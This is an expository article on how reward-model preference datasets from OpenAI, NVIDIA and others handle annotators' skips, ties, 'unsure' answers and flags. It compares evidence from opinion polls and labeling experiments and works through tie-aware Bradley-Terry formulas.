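Annotators labeled 7.9 percent of the reward model's training prompts "ambiguous", so they did not skip every doubtful prompt. That would be about 2,600 prompts if they had checked all 33,207 for ambiguity, but OpenAI changed the labels during the project, so annotators didn't apply each label to every prompt. The share of ambiguous prompts was probably higher among all those annotators saw, since the ones they skipped are unlikely to be in the dataset.

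A ranking of responses to an ambiguous prompt can still be sound. OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation counted asking for clarification as helpful when a prompt was too confusing, so an annotator could rank a response that did so above a wild guess without knowing what the user meant. But if two responses make different guesses, the ranking may only reflect which guess the annotator shares.

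OpenAI also had annotators rank responses to sensitive prompts. They labeled 6.9 percent of the training prompts as having sensitive content, 7.7 percent as asking for an opinion and 1.1 percent as asking for a moral judgment. OpenAI had picked them partly for how well they recognized toxic, sexual, political or other text that could provoke strong negative feelings. A prompt like the one about the dying father would probably have stayed in the data, perhaps with a label.

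### How often did NVIDIA's annotators skip?

HelpSteer2-Preference annotators skipped tasks they could not rate effectively. Fewer than 10 percent of samples had under three usable answers, but Wang and colleagues do not separate skipped tasks from "neither" answers in that figure.

Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate of how many answers were missing. The dataset has 9,125 samples with up to three written justifications each, or 27,375 at most. It contains 24,698 justifications, after the researchers removed 7.6 percent for not containing a verdict. There must have been about 26,700 before the removal, so about 650 were missing, or 2.4 percent of the possible total. If each missing justification were from a different sample, about 7 percent of samples would lack one, which fits the figure of under 10 percent.

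Annotators probably skipped or answered "neither" more often than this. NVIDIA collected up to five answers per sample and kept three, so if one of five annotators skipped a task, the dataset still has three answers for it. A task that every annotator skipped is presumably missing from the dataset.

The gaps left by skipped tasks have no reasons attached. An annotator who didn't know enough physics to compare two explanations would leave the same gap as one who didn't want to rank candor against gentleness.

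### Prompts that nobody was supposed to judge

NVIDIA's guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* listed eleven flags for unsuitable tasks, some of which applied only to certain groups of annotators. An annotator who selected any flag did not rate or compare the responses. The table sorts the flags by their likely purpose.

| Likely purpose | What annotators had to flag |
|---|---|
| Keep annotators to what they can judge | Tasks that need coding skills or fluency in another language, if NVIDIA had not hired the annotator for those skills |
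| Leave out tasks the models could not do or that are hard to judge fairly | Requests that need internet access, files, images or today's date; events after July 2024; responses of over 2,000 words; questions about the assistant itself |
| Protect privacy and copyright | Real people's personal information; requests for word-for-word lyrics, scripts or passages from books |
| Avoid harm | Requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice; requests for unsafe content, which includes illegal or unethical activities, sexually explicit text, hate speech, bullying and profanity |

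Unlike a skip, a flag records why an annotator did not judge a task. But NVIDIA had to choose the list of reasons in advance, and nearly all of them concern the prompt. An annotator who understands the prompt and both responses but doesn't want to rank them has no flag to select.

There is also no flag for an unclear prompt. OpenAI told annotators to skip the most unclear prompts, while NVIDIA told its annotators to generally prefer the response that dealt with the ambiguity. Even if a conversation began with nonsense, NVIDIA's annotators were supposed to judge how well each response handled it.

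NVIDIA had already used automated and manual checks to remove potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the flags for unsafe content were a second filter. The paper does not report how many tasks annotators flagged, or what happened if one annotator flagged a task and others judged it.

### The conflicts that flags remove

The guidelines told annotators to apply the flags regardless of the user's intent or how explicit the request was. For example, annotators had to flag a novelist's question about what ingredients a hero could use to build a makeshift bomb and escape from prison, and a request for a dialogue in which a patient with self-harm tendencies seeks help from a psychologist. They also had to flag "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" as a request for high-risk advice.

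Good responses to these prompts can differ because they prioritize different values. One response to the novelist might supply convincing details, while another keeps the scene vague in case someone copies it. A response to the depressed user might talk through the problem or mainly urge the user to call a crisis line. People also disagree about how bluntly to describe a poor prognosis, or how far to respect someone's wish to make a risky investment. If annotators followed the guidelines, they never compared responses to such prompts, so they had no chance to resolve these conflicts or decline to.

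The dying-parent prompt is a borderline case. The woman asks about a confession, not about medicine or money, but her father is terminally ill and she sold his house to pay her debts. A cautious annotator might flag it, while another might compare the responses.

Many milder conflicts between honesty and kindness, such as whether to tell a friend that her novel is dull, would go unflagged. Many political questions would too, because there was no flag for controversial opinions.

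The flags also affect what annotators could record about refusals. The guidelines had a checkbox for an "unwarranted refusal", which counted as a fault in a response. But the guidelines also removed most prompts that warranted a refusal on safety grounds, so the refusals left in the data are probably mostly unwarranted. A reward model trained only on this data might learn to score refusals too low. NVIDIA has since added other data, including the synthetic safety examples in the training mix for Nemotron 3 Nano's reward model.

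A reward model can still have preferences about unsafe prompts when its training data leaves them out. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer2-Preference had no unsafe prompts or responses. Reward models trained from scratch on its comparisons scored between 90.5 and 94.6 in RewardBench's safety category, which tests whether a model prefers a refusal or a response that complies with an unsafe request.

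They must have learned much of this elsewhere. NVIDIA built them from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 82.8 on the same tasks when the researchers used it as a judge without further training. The way it judges refusals probably came largely from Meta's training. When annotators skip a conflict, the finished reward model may therefore still favor one side because of decisions another company made earlier.

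### Google's raters and the right to skip

Skipping can also pass a task to someone more knowledgeable. Google let some of the contractors who evaluate its Gemini models skip tasks for this reason, but reportedly stopped in December 2024. The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, and rated responses for qualities such as truthfulness. Before the change, a contractor without a scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area*.

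TechCrunch first reported the change after seeing internal guidance, and Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the old and new wording. The earlier guidelines told contractors to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new ones said that they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge" and should instead rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject.

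Contractors could still skip a task only if a large part of the information was missing, or if it had harmful content that required special consent forms to evaluate. The exception for harmful content resembles NVIDIA's flags, but the mention of consent forms suggests that Google had other people evaluate this material instead of leaving it out.

One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, which doesn't require expertise in the subject. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters only about the parts they understood.

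Whether that is right depends on what Google does with the notes. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about heart medication. Twenty have medical training and pick the more accurate answer 90 percent of the time, while the other 80 do so 55 percent of the time. Together they are right 62 percent of the time. If the 80 attach a note and Google sets aside their verdicts on accuracy, it still has the verdicts of the 20 with training, and it can use the other 80 people's comments on formatting. If nobody reads the notes, the new rule has replaced 80 skips with verdicts that are little better than guesses.

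Google also told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems are working. If so, the change mainly affected evaluation, and there is no evidence that it added guesses to a reward model's training data. The ratings could still affect training indirectly, since a company may change how it trains a model after seeing poor ratings.

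For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, NVIDIA required annotators who judged science prompts to have a degree in a relevant subject, and those who judged code to have software engineering experience. It also encouraged annotators to check claims with a search engine. This approach costs more than asking everyone to rate everything, but fewer annotators have to choose between skipping a task and guessing.

Working conditions may also affect how often people skip tasks. Feedbagel's *Human Contract Workers Describe Grueling Conditions Training Google's AI Systems*, an aggregator's digest of a press report, mentions tight deadlines and low pay. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the ways workers lack control over their work.

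Such pressure could lead to more skips or fewer. A worker with a few minutes per task might skip a long medical answer because checking it would take too long. But if skips are unpaid, or if the worker suspects that a supervisor counts them, picking a side quickly is safest. Without knowing how a company pays for skipped tasks, an outsider can't tell whether a low skip rate means that annotators found the tasks easy.

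### Comments as a check on the data

In OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, annotators wrote notes on what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. When they compared the summaries, they could also explain their decision or raise concerns about the question on the website.

Reading the summary before the post can expose problems that are easy to miss once someone knows the facts. In one Reddit post, a pet owner writes that Comfortis is the only flea treatment that has worked. A summary written by OpenAI's model lists Comfortis among the products that fleas are becoming resistant to. An annotator who had read only the summary would probably write that Comfortis was failing, then find the opposite in the post. The note could help the annotator choose, but only the choice was used to train the reward model.

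The explanations were useful when annotators' judgments surprised the researchers. Annotators rated the first three sentences of news articles higher than the human-written summaries, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. To make sure this was not an error, the researchers looked at a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, annotators had preferred the opening sentences by 3 points or more.

The explanations for those 20 made sense. Thirteen of the human-written summaries left out a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. Ten added information that was not in the article. Without the comments, the researchers might have attributed these ratings to carelessness. Removing the ratings would have improved the human-written summaries' relative score by about half a point.

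Comments could help with non-choices in the same way. If an annotator clicks the middle of the scale and writes that both summaries are fine, a researcher can treat it as a tie. If the annotator writes that the post makes no sense, the researcher can drop the task. But someone has to read the comments, which is practical for 20 strange cases and much harder for tens of thousands of ordinary ones.

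### A verdict in the first sentence

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA wanted comments that a program could read. It gave annotators little guidance on how to justify their choices, except to call the responses "@Response 1" and "@Response 2". The comments averaged 483 characters. A verdict such as "@Response 1 is better" appeared only in the first sentence of 57.6 percent of comments, only in the last sentence of 7.3 percent, and in both sentences of 27.5 percent.

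The other 7.6 percent, about 2,000 comments by the estimate above, had no verdict. Wang and colleagues found that some of these listed the strengths and weaknesses of each response without comparing them. Others compared the responses on particular points without naming an overall winner, and some described the two as equal.

These are the comments most likely to reveal a non-choice, and the researchers excluded all of them. They decided against having a language model rewrite the comments, because it might make things up, and against adding a verdict based on the annotator's numerical answer, because the verdict might contradict the rest of the text. That was reasonable, since they needed text in a standard format. But they appear to have kept the annotators' answers, so someone who wrote that the responses were equal could still count as having a slight preference.

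The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* prevented the problem by requiring a verdict in the first sentence. After a "neither" answer, annotators had to begin with "@Response 1 is as unhelpful as @Response 2".

In NVIDIA's data collection, annotators who rated one response 1 and the other 2 for helpfulness could still call both invalid, but they then had to write that the two were equally unhelpful, which did not match their ratings. When NVIDIA removed the samples with "neither" answers, it also removed the comments on them.

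The guidelines also banned vague statements and first-person phrases such as "I think that". This probably made the comments clearer, but also removed the most natural ways of expressing doubt. An annotator could not write "I can't decide between these" and had only 10 to 50 words to qualify the verdict. The average justification fell to 215 characters, and to 144 in the multilingual part.

Annotators had more space, 50 to 250 words, to explain their helpfulness rating for each response, but they could not mention the other response there. In the dying-parent example, an annotator could write that A was mostly helpful because it was honest and, separately, that B was mostly helpful because it was kind. A reader who compared the two comments might suspect a conflict, but the annotator would still have to begin the justification for the choice by naming a winner.

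Comments on such conflicts were probably rare anyway. Wang and colleagues had a language model classify the HelpSteer2 justifications, and it classified 16.0 percent as discussing the responses' truthfulness and only 0.5 percent as discussing their empathy. The researchers took the low figures for style as a sign that their guidelines had kept annotators focused on substance. The prompts may also have given annotators few reasons to think about empathy.

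### Training a model to give reasons

The same researchers tested whether the justifications could improve a reward model. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, as what they called a Pairwise Justifier, to read a prompt and two responses, write an explanation like the annotators' and end with a verdict. A program extracted the winner from the verdict. The researchers compared this model with versions that learned from less text and with ordinary reward models.

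| What the model learned from | RewardBench score | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training, used as a judge | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Full justifications | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| Only the sentence with the verdict | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Only the winner's number | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Choices, in an ordinary reward model with the standard loss | 91.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |

Training a model on the full justifications was better than no training, but training it on only "1" or "2" worked better still. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why people prefer a response, and that this may be more effective than imitating their explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 general tasks with free-form comments, and that more structured comments or different subjects could change the result.

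The 3.4-point gap between the full justifications and the ordinary reward model has at least two causes. The version that learned only the winner's number scored 1.5 points below the ordinary model, although neither used the comments, so that part of the gap comes from the method. An ordinary reward model scores one response at a time, while a Pairwise Justifier has to compare two at once, which the researchers suspect is harder.

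The remaining 1.9 points are the difference between training on the number alone and training on the full text. Some of this gap may arise because a typical justification has about 100 words and the model learns to predict all of them, including the annotator's habits of phrasing, so the word that decides the winner is only a tiny part of what it learns. When the model learns only the number, all of the training goes into predicting it.

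The results by category are more favorable to the comments. On Chat-Hard, which tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one, the full justifications beat both the number alone and the ordinary reward model. The large losses were in Reasoning, which covers math and code. NVIDIA had left coding prompts out of this dataset, so a model could learn little about code from the annotators' comments. The researchers report one score for each version without error bars, so a difference of 2 points on Chat-Hard is only weak evidence that the justifications help.

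Using up to three justifications per task instead of one also raised the overall score, from 86.1 to 88.1. The researchers think this is because several annotators give more varied reasons for the same choice. The gain suggests that the comments contained useful information beyond the verdict.

The experiment can't show whether comments would help identify non-choices. Every RewardBench task has a better response, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that two responses are equal or that people would refuse to rank them. The researchers had also removed the comments without a verdict before training. To test this, they would have had to keep those comments and check whether a model could use them to tell a tie from a conflict.

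For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA let models write their own reasons instead. *HelpSteer3-Preference* describes a generative reward model that reasons about two responses, then predicts their helpfulness ratings and ranking. In training, its reward was

reward = −(error in rating 1 + error in rating 2 + error in ranking),

with a further 100 points off if it broke the required format. If the model is 1 point off on one rating and 1 point off on the ranking, its reward is −2.

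This formula leaves out the annotators' comments. The model can use any reasoning as long as its numbers match theirs. These models did better than ordinary reward models trained on the same data, so written reasoning can help a model judge responses. But the model produced that reasoning itself, and an annotator's remark that the two responses were too different to rank would not have affected the model.

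### Writing criteria instead of choosing

Some companies now pay people to write down what makes a response good before anyone judges one. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) describes a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya, who found such work through the data company Mercor. She and several hundred others wrote questions users might ask a chatbot, then wrote an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

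The article attributes the demand for this work to the lack of objective tests outside fields such as programming. A computer can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars paying professionals to define good work in their fields. OpenAI and Anthropic have been Mercor customers.

Katya had no pair of responses to compare in her first project, so she couldn't call a tie or refuse to choose. The difficulty arises earlier, when someone writes the criteria. In the case of the woman who sold her father's house, a writer could list both "encourages honesty" and "spares the father distress" without ranking them. But if a company wants a single score for each response, someone still has to decide how much each item counts.

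## Does offering a tie or "unsure" option make preference data better or worse?

A tie option improves data used to evaluate a finished model, because researchers can see how often people found no winner. Whether it improves data used to train a reward model depends on what annotators would do without it. Some might look harder and find a small but real difference, which is useful data, but those who have no preference and choose anyway add noise. The evidence on how many annotators do each is mostly indirect, and much of it comes from opinion polls.

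### Lost preferences and added noise

One argument for forcing a choice is that a tie option lets annotators avoid careful reading. Comparing two long answers can take several minutes, while clicking "about the same" takes a second, and a supervisor can seldom prove that the click was wrong. NVIDIA's researchers left out the option for this reason. Weak preferences can also be worth collecting, as OpenAI found when it kept low-confidence answers in its summarization data.

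Ties are especially wasteful when researchers can collect only a few judgments. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used 400 human comparisons to train a simulated robot to open a window. Five volunteers watched pairs of animations and pressed the left or right arrow key. The researchers asked them to avoid ties "so that every query yields a decision".

Each animation also showed the clip's total reward as a soft reference, so a volunteer who saw no difference could have picked the clip with the higher total. That may have been a good way to train the robot, but the choice would not have reflected the volunteer's own judgment.

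The main argument against forcing a choice is that annotators with no preference may follow a shared cue, and unlike random picks, those picks don't cancel out over many pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues warn about answers that change with the wording or the order of the responses, because a reward model shouldn't learn from either.

The order in which two responses appear can decide which one an AI judge picks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 predicted which of two responses a user had preferred, once in each order. Its pick changed with the order in 65 of 291 pairs, even though the user had called one response much better in all of them. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted such reversals by its AI judges as ties. A human annotator usually sees a pair in only one order, so researchers can't tell whether the other order would have changed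 the answer.

Length is harder to interpret. In the same 291 pairs from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a response written with the user's memories was more likely to win when it was longer than the other response. People with strong preferences can therefore favor length too, so choosing the longer response doesn't prove that the annotator had no preference.

A formula from Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, helps put numbers on the trade-off. Let δ be the amount by which the better model's share of the choices exceeds one half. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference, researchers need about

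n = 2.63 / δ²

judgments that name a winner. Suppose annotators would call 20 of every 100 pairs a tie if they could, and split 60 to 40 on the others. The table shows how many judgments researchers would need in total.

| What annotators can do | Better model's share of the choices | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tie, which researchers then drop | 60% | 329, of which 263 name a winner |
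| Only choose, and none of the 20 would-be ties hides a preference | 58% | 411 |
| Only choose, and 10 of the 20 hide a preference like everyone else's | 59% | 325 |
| Only choose, and all 20 hide such a preference | 60% | 263 |

In this example, forcing a choice works as well as offering a tie option if annotators have a preference in a little under half of the would-be ties, and those preferences are as reliable as the rest. Weak preferences are usually less reliable, so the share needed is probably higher in practice. The calculation also assumes that people without a preference pick at random. If they choose by length or position instead, collecting more judgments won't remove the error.

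### "Don't know" in opinion polls

Pollsters have argued about the same trade-off for decades. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick et al., 2002) analyzed nine experiments on offering a "no opinion" option, drawn from three household surveys conducted in person or by telephone around 1990. The option appealed most to the people with the least education. Offering it reduced the number of usable answers without improving their quality.

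The researchers concluded that the option encourages satisficing, which means settling for a good-enough answer instead of making the effort to form an opinion. Many survey organizations followed their advice and stopped offering it. But the result on education also fits the opposing view, since people with less education may more often lack an opinion on a policy question.

In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) tested the advice again online. They recruited 4,810 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked whether they supported or opposed eight policies. A random half also saw a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions.

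In the half with a "don't know" option, people chose it or skipped 15 percent of the time. In the other half, people skipped 10 times out of 19,240. The difference was largest for questions about taxes, where 38.5 percent answered "don't know" about the estate tax and 20 percent about capital gains. A Skip button may be a poor substitute for a visible "don't know" option. One participant answered "don't know" to the estate tax question, later saw it again without that option, and wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

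On average, the option moved support only about 1 percentage point away from an even split, which could be chance. The effects were larger among people who knew little about politics. With the option, 39 percent of those who gave an opinion wanted to keep the estate tax, compared with nearly half without it. Well-informed people gave almost the same answers either way. On three of the eight questions, even the less informed group showed no shift in the expected direction.

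Elkjær and Wlezien expected people without an opinion to guess at random. Random guessing alone can't explain the estate tax result, because it would bring the figure close to 50 percent only if nearly everyone guessed. If half of the less informed group had no opinion, those people would have had to favor keeping the tax by about 59 to 41. The answers appeared in random order, so their position can't explain such a preference, but keeping a tax may have felt safer than abolishing it. With only about 430 less informed people in each half of the sample, chance may also explain some of the shift.

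### How an annotator differs from a poll respondent

The poll results apply only partly to paid comparisons. A poll respondent can't learn how the estate tax works from the questionnaire, but an annotator can reread both responses. Missing preferences are mainly a problem for questions of value, which for Ghafouri and colleagues include political neutrality and emotional support. The poll results are therefore more relevant to the dying-parent pair than to a choice between working and broken code.

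"Don't know" also differs from a tie. It usually means the respondent lacks information or an opinion, so the polls are better evidence about an "unsure" button than about an "equally good" one. Some survey researchers suspect that people choose a neutral midpoint to avoid admitting that they don't know. If so, an interface with "about the same" but no "unsure" would record doubt as a tie.

Annotators also have different incentives from the people in the online poll, who answered eight policy questions. An annotator may judge hundreds of pairs for pay, which makes shortcuts more tempting. But a tie option makes careless work easier to find. A careless annotator will probably produce an unusual number of ties, which a supervisor can count and check against pairs with a clear winner. Removing the tie button doesn't make that person read more carefully. They will click A or B at random instead,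 and each click will look like a preference.

### Experiments that changed the labeling screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues showed in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) that the layout of a labeling screen can affect both the labels and the models trained on them. They randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts and asked them to mark hate speech and offensive language in tweets. All five groups labeled the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per tweet in each group.

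| Layout | Marked as offensive | Marked as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen with "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

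On the single screen, annotators could answer that a tweet was neither offensive nor hateful with one click on "neither", and they marked the fewest tweets as offensive or hateful. This fits the idea that annotators choose an answer that saves them work when one is available. But "neither" was a judgment about the tweet, unlike "unsure", and the experiment can't isolate the effect of that button because the layouts also differed in the number of screens.

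The researchers then trained BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each layout. The model trained on single-screen labels was the worst at predicting offensive language on all five sets of test labels, including those from its own layout. Its accuracy on the combined test set was 77.2 percent, compared with 79.2 to 80.2 percent for the others. This suggests that the quickest layout produced labels that were harder to learn from. At predicting hate speech, however, the single-screen model was about average.

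*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) is a study closer to RLHF, in which people compared sequences of an agent's actions. Changes to the interface and to people's training shifted the preferences they expressed, even though the underlying reward stayed the same. Designers can therefore affect people's answers without adding or removing answer options.

Neither experiment gave some annotators a tie button and withheld it from others, so the button's effect on comparisons of AI responses can only be inferred.

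### What people do with a middle option

Recent collections that kept a middle option show how often annotators use it, and sometimes whether they use it sensibly. The most informative example is *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether language models can ignore misleading hints without also ignoring useful ones. Annotators compared 1,500 pairs of responses to check the study's automatic scoring. They could choose A, B, "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge", and the instructions did not ask them to pick between equivalent answers.

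| Collection | Who judged | Non-choices | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's analysis of Arena votes | Visitors to a public website | Median tie rate of 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for nearly even models | Dropped them |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | People judging answers to their own questions | 148 of 821 judgments (18.0%) were "about the same" | Left them out of training and testing |
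| Sun and colleagues | People with science or engineering degrees | 548 ties (36.5%) and 124 "both bad / cannot judge" (8.3%) | Counted each as half a win for both sides |

The Arena figures are some evidence against the effort argument. Ties were more common when the models were closely matched. If visitors chose ties mainly to avoid reading, ties should be about equally common for every pair of models. However, Arena's visitors are volunteers and may have less reason to rush than someone paid by the task.

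Sun and colleagues provide a stricter check because most of their comparisons had a known right answer. In 1,000 of them, annotators judged two responses to a single version of a question. These judgments matched the automatic scoring 97.2 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the type of question, even though about half were non-choices. An annotator who clicked "tie" to save effort would often have disagreed with the scoring. Forcing a choice on all 1,500 pairs would have created 672 winners, mostly in pairs where both responses were right or both were wrong.

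But these annotators also saw the correct answer, so checking took little work. Annotators are more tempted to call a tie when they have to verify two long explanations without help. The high agreement therefore shows that people can use a tie option accurately, but not that they will when the task is hard.

The separate labels were also less informative than they could have been. "Both bad / cannot judge" covered wrong answers, malformed answers and cases an annotator couldn't judge reliably. In the analysis, the researchers treated all of these as ties. This was harmless for counting wins, but someone training a model on the data would have reason to distinguish two correct answers from two wrong ones.

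In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, many ties probably meant that participants saw two different answers and would have been equally happy with either. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the most substantial differences related to memory, yet participants still called 18.0 percent of the pairs "about the same". They were judging answers to their own questions, using facts about their own lives, so few of them can have lacked the knowledge to choose.

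### Asking again after three days

If people repeat an answer after they have had time to forget it, that answer is more likely to reflect a real preference. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found 68.0 percent agreement after three days, with higher agreement when the first preference was stronger. Participants preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent) when they had called it "much better", compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better".

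The researchers kept only the 291 "much better" judgments to avoid the less consistent answers. This excluded 382 slight preferences and all 148 ties, nearly two thirds of the data. But the consistency rates for strong and slight preferences differ by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 22, so there are too few repeated judgments to show that slight preferences are less stable.

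The 58.6 percent figure may also understate how stable slight preferences are, because the researchers counted a repeat as consistent only if the person preferred the same response again. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, just like someone who switched sides. If people had answered at random the second time, but still chosen the midpoint 18 percent of the time, they would have preferred the same response again only 41 percent of the time, so the slight preferences probably contain some information.

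Annotators had originally chosen a response in all 75 repeated comparisons, so the study couldn't test whether ties are stable. If asked again, people who saw no difference should call another tie, while people who had called a tie to save effort might choose a side. If several people who had called the same pair a tie later favored the same response, the tie option would have hidden a shared preference.

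### Choosing a format for a purpose

Researchers comparing two finished models have little reason to force a choice. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a suitable format. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 and could mark common faults. They then chose "much better" or "slightly better" for either side, or "Tie". Cohere counted a tie as half a win. Researchers can use the ratings to tell a tie between two excellent responses from a tie between two poor ones.

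Cohere also found that accounting for preference strength did not change the models' ranking, but that the five-point scale made annotators more confident in their answers. A simpler format can be enough for a small check. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, annotators judging 150 pairs had a single "Tie" button for both comparable quality and the lack of a clear winner. The researchers could report a tie rate, but not how many ties came from annotators who thought the responses equally good.

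For training a reward model, a forced choice is easiest to defend when the criterion is clear and judgments are expensive to collect, as when annotators judge a robot opening a window. Annotators who can't answer "tie" may look again and find a difference that matters. Forcing a choice is less risky if annotators also record how strong their preference is, although those with no preference still have to report a slight one.

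The polls are a better reason to offer "unsure" when questions involve values or subjects that many annotators don't know well. The people who most needed "don't know" in those polls were the least informed, and forcing them to answer changed the result for their group. A separate tie option would distinguish annotators who are unsure from those who understand both responses and think them equally good. Neither option quite fits an annotator who refuses to rank honesty against comfort.

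Researchers can also avoid part of the trade-off by asking a follow-up question. Some pollsters let people say they are neutral and then ask which way they lean. Researchers could likewise ask annotators who clicked "about the same" which response they would pick if they had to choose. They would then have both the tie and the lean, and could test whether the lean improves a reward model. Reporting a tie would also take longer than making a choice, so annotators would have less reason to use ties as a shortcut, though some might avoid them to skip the extra question.

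A direct test would show the same pairs of AI responses to three randomly assigned groups, one with a forced choice, one with a tie option and one with the follow-up question. Researchers could then train a reward model on each group's answers and test every model on the answers from all the groups, following the approach of the five-layout experiment by Kern and colleagues. Testing only on forced choices would favor the forced-choice format, because it wouldn't measure whether a reward model can predict when people see two responses as equal.

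## What does a reward model learn when non-choices are dropped, split or forced?

A reward model trained on the same answers can score one response slightly higher than another, much higher, or lower, depending on how researchers handle the non-choices. Suppose 100 annotators compare responses A and B to one prompt. Thirty prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 50 would decline to choose if the interface let them. Researchers can drop the 50, split each of their votes between A and B, or force them to choose. If researchers instead delete the whole pair, the data contain no direct comparison of A and B.

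### One pair, 100 annotators

The standard loss, added up over all the recorded choices between A and B, is lowest when

reward gap = ln(votes for A / votes for B).

| What happens to the 50 | Votes for A and B | Reward gap | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers drop them | 30 and 20 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Each counts as half a vote for A and half for B | 55 and 45 | 0.20 | 55% |
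| They have to choose, and pick at random | 55 and 45 on average | 0.20 on average | 55% |
| They have to choose, and follow a rule that favors A | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 80% |
| They have to choose, and follow a rule that favors B | 30 and 70 | −0.85 | 30% |

Dropping the 50 non-choices gives the same gap between the scores as if those people had never taken part. Only the 30 votes for A and the 20 for B count, and they balance when A is 0.41 ahead. Counting each non-choice as half a vote for A and half for B (a soft label of 0.5) reduces the gap to 0.20. These half votes have no effect while the scores are equal, so training starts by raising A above B just as it would without them, but they pull the scores back together once a gap opens.

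Random picks have the same effect on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) prove this for the general case in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. If people who see a tie choose at random, the reward model learns the share of wins plus half the share of ties. But random picks add noise, and in about 6 percent of such experiments, chance alone would leave B with more votes than A.

People who follow a rule are a bigger problem. If all 50 follow an instruction such as NVIDIA's "prefer the shorter" and A is shorter, the gap between A and B is more than three times as large as it would be if they were dropped. If B is shorter, B ranks above A.

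Reinforcement learning can magnify these differences. Under the formula that Liu, Ge and Zhu use for the ideal result, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the assistant close to its starting model. They set β to 0.1 in their experiments. If the starting model writes A and B equally often, the ideal assistant would choose A 98 percent of the time with a gap of 0.41, and 88 percent of the time with a gap of 0.20. Actual training only approximates this ideal, but a modest change in how researchers count ties can clearly affect how often users see each response.

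### Two formulas that allow for ties

Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry model more than fifty years ago to give ties their own probability. Butler and Whelan (2000) describe the version that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970 in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model and its extensions*. Each response has a strength s = e^r, where r is its score. The three outcomes then have probabilities in the proportions

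A wins : B wins : tie = s_A : s_B : ν√(s_A s_B).

The tie parameter ν (nu) sets how common ties are. For a given ν, ties are most likely when the two strengths are equal.

Fitting this to the 100 annotators gives a win ratio of s_A/s_B = 30/20, so the reward gap is ln 1.5 = 0.41. ν is the number of ties divided by the square root of the product of the two win counts, which is 50/√(30 × 20) = 2.04.

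P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started from a different idea in 1967. They reasoned that a judge can't perceive very small differences, and declares a tie when the perceived difference is below some threshold, α (alpha). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, write the result as

P(A wins) = sigmoid(gap − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−gap − α)

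with the remaining probability going to ties. The first line has the same form as Meta's margin loss, with α as the margin.

In the example, sigmoid(gap − α) = 0.30, so gap − α = ln(30/70) = −0.85. Likewise, −gap − α = ln(20/80) = −1.39. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a gap of 0.27, and adding them gives α = 1.12. Papers usually report the parameter as θ = e^α, which is 3.06 here.

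Both formulas reproduce the 30, 20 and 50 exactly, so this pair's data can't determine which one is right. But the formulas imply different gaps, 0.41 for Davidson's and 0.27 for Rao and Kupper's. Dropping the ties gives 0.41, which is correct under Davidson's formula but too large under Rao and Kupper's. Splitting them gives 0.20, which is too small under both.

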